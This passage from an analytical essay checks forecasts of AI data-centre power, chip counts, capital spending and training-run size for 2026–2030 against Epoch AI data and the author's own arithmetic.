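We can use the same figures to test SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 GW. The 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 needed about 17 GW of IT power, if the world's chips were as efficient as OpenAI's. If installation takes three months, another 26 million would come into use during 2026. At the power rating of Nvidia's GB200, they would need about 21 GW, bringing the total to 38 GW. Using Patel's estimate that the world is adding 30 GW this year, the total would instead be 47 GW (all own arithmetic). SemiAnalysis's forecast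 falls between these totals, which is impressive because it was made in early 2024, when AI used only a few gigawatts.

Epoch AI's public count of data centres cannot confirm it, because the count leaves out many smaller and older sites, and the 99 it covers have only 15.7 GW of IT power. But those 99 are enough to rule out the International Energy Agency's 2024 estimate, equivalent to about 10 GW for all AI in 2026. They have 20.4 GW of capacity including cooling, and such sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity, so they alone consume 12 to 16 GW (own arithmetic).

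### Spending

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and plan a similar increase in 2026. If spending grows at that pace and reaches the $1 trillion rate in December, the 2026 total will be about $780 billion (own arithmetic). Aschenbrenner expected $500 billion and Dean $600 billion.

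Part of the excess is due to a higher price for computing. Dean expected an H100-equivalent to cost $20,000 in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of about $32,000 at Colossus 2 and about $31,000 at the Abilene campus (own arithmetic). The industry is therefore buying more computing than Dean expected, but by a much smaller margin than the spending alone would suggest.

Dean's figures for the leading company were close. He forecast that it would spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Dean also expected the leading company's annualized revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by the middle of the year.

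### The tests still to come

Most of the figures on which the forecasts differ are for 2027 or later. Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027, and at the current growth in sales the world would pass that number around August of that year (own arithmetic). Anthropic's forecast of a 2 GW training run is also for 2027. EPRI's 1–2 GW run, Anthropic's 5 GW run, SemiAnalysis's 80 GW and Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster are all for 2028. Nesov's forecast is too recent to score because his 2026 figures describe models and contracts that mostly existed when he wrote it.

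Construction sites give some early evidence on cluster size. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027, or about 2.1 GW with cooling, so there will probably be a data centre large enough for Anthropic's 2 GW training run. The forecasts for 2028 look less likely to be met. The largest project Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due for completion in the second quarter of 2028 with 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That is little more than half of Anthropic's figure for 2028 and about a quarter of Aschenbrenner's (own arithmetic).

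A larger site could still appear in time. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and SpaceXAI took less than 16 months to go from clearing land beside an existing building to 946 MW at Colossus 2. Companies could also connect several sites. But projections can also fall, as when Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents on 30 October.

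Aschenbrenner's success in 2026 is weak evidence for his forecast of 100 GW in 2030, because his main error has had little time to grow. At one site, computing power per watt has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. A power forecast that assumed no such gain would be about twice as high as it should be after two years, and his low starting point hid most of that error. After six years, the forecast would be more than eight times too high. If the records for computing power and electrical power at one site both kept growing at their present rates from August 2026, the largest site in August 2030 would have about 130 million H100-equivalents but only 26 GW of IT power (own arithmetic).

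The plans for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana already show this change. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.6 GW of IT power in 2028. That is 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic), about half of what Colossus 2 needs.

Chip supply was also easier to forecast for 2026 than for 2030. Companies had already ordered many of the 2026 chips and started building the data centres for them in 2024 and 2025, whereas supply in 2030 depends on factories that aren't finished yet and on spending, which can't keep rising 70% a year for long.

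Forecasts of training runs will soon be harder to meet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* correctly projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It also calculated that, if past trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million. That is more than Epoch AI now expects at any single site before 2028, so for a run that size by then, a developer would have to connect several of its largest campuses and use most of their chips to train one model.
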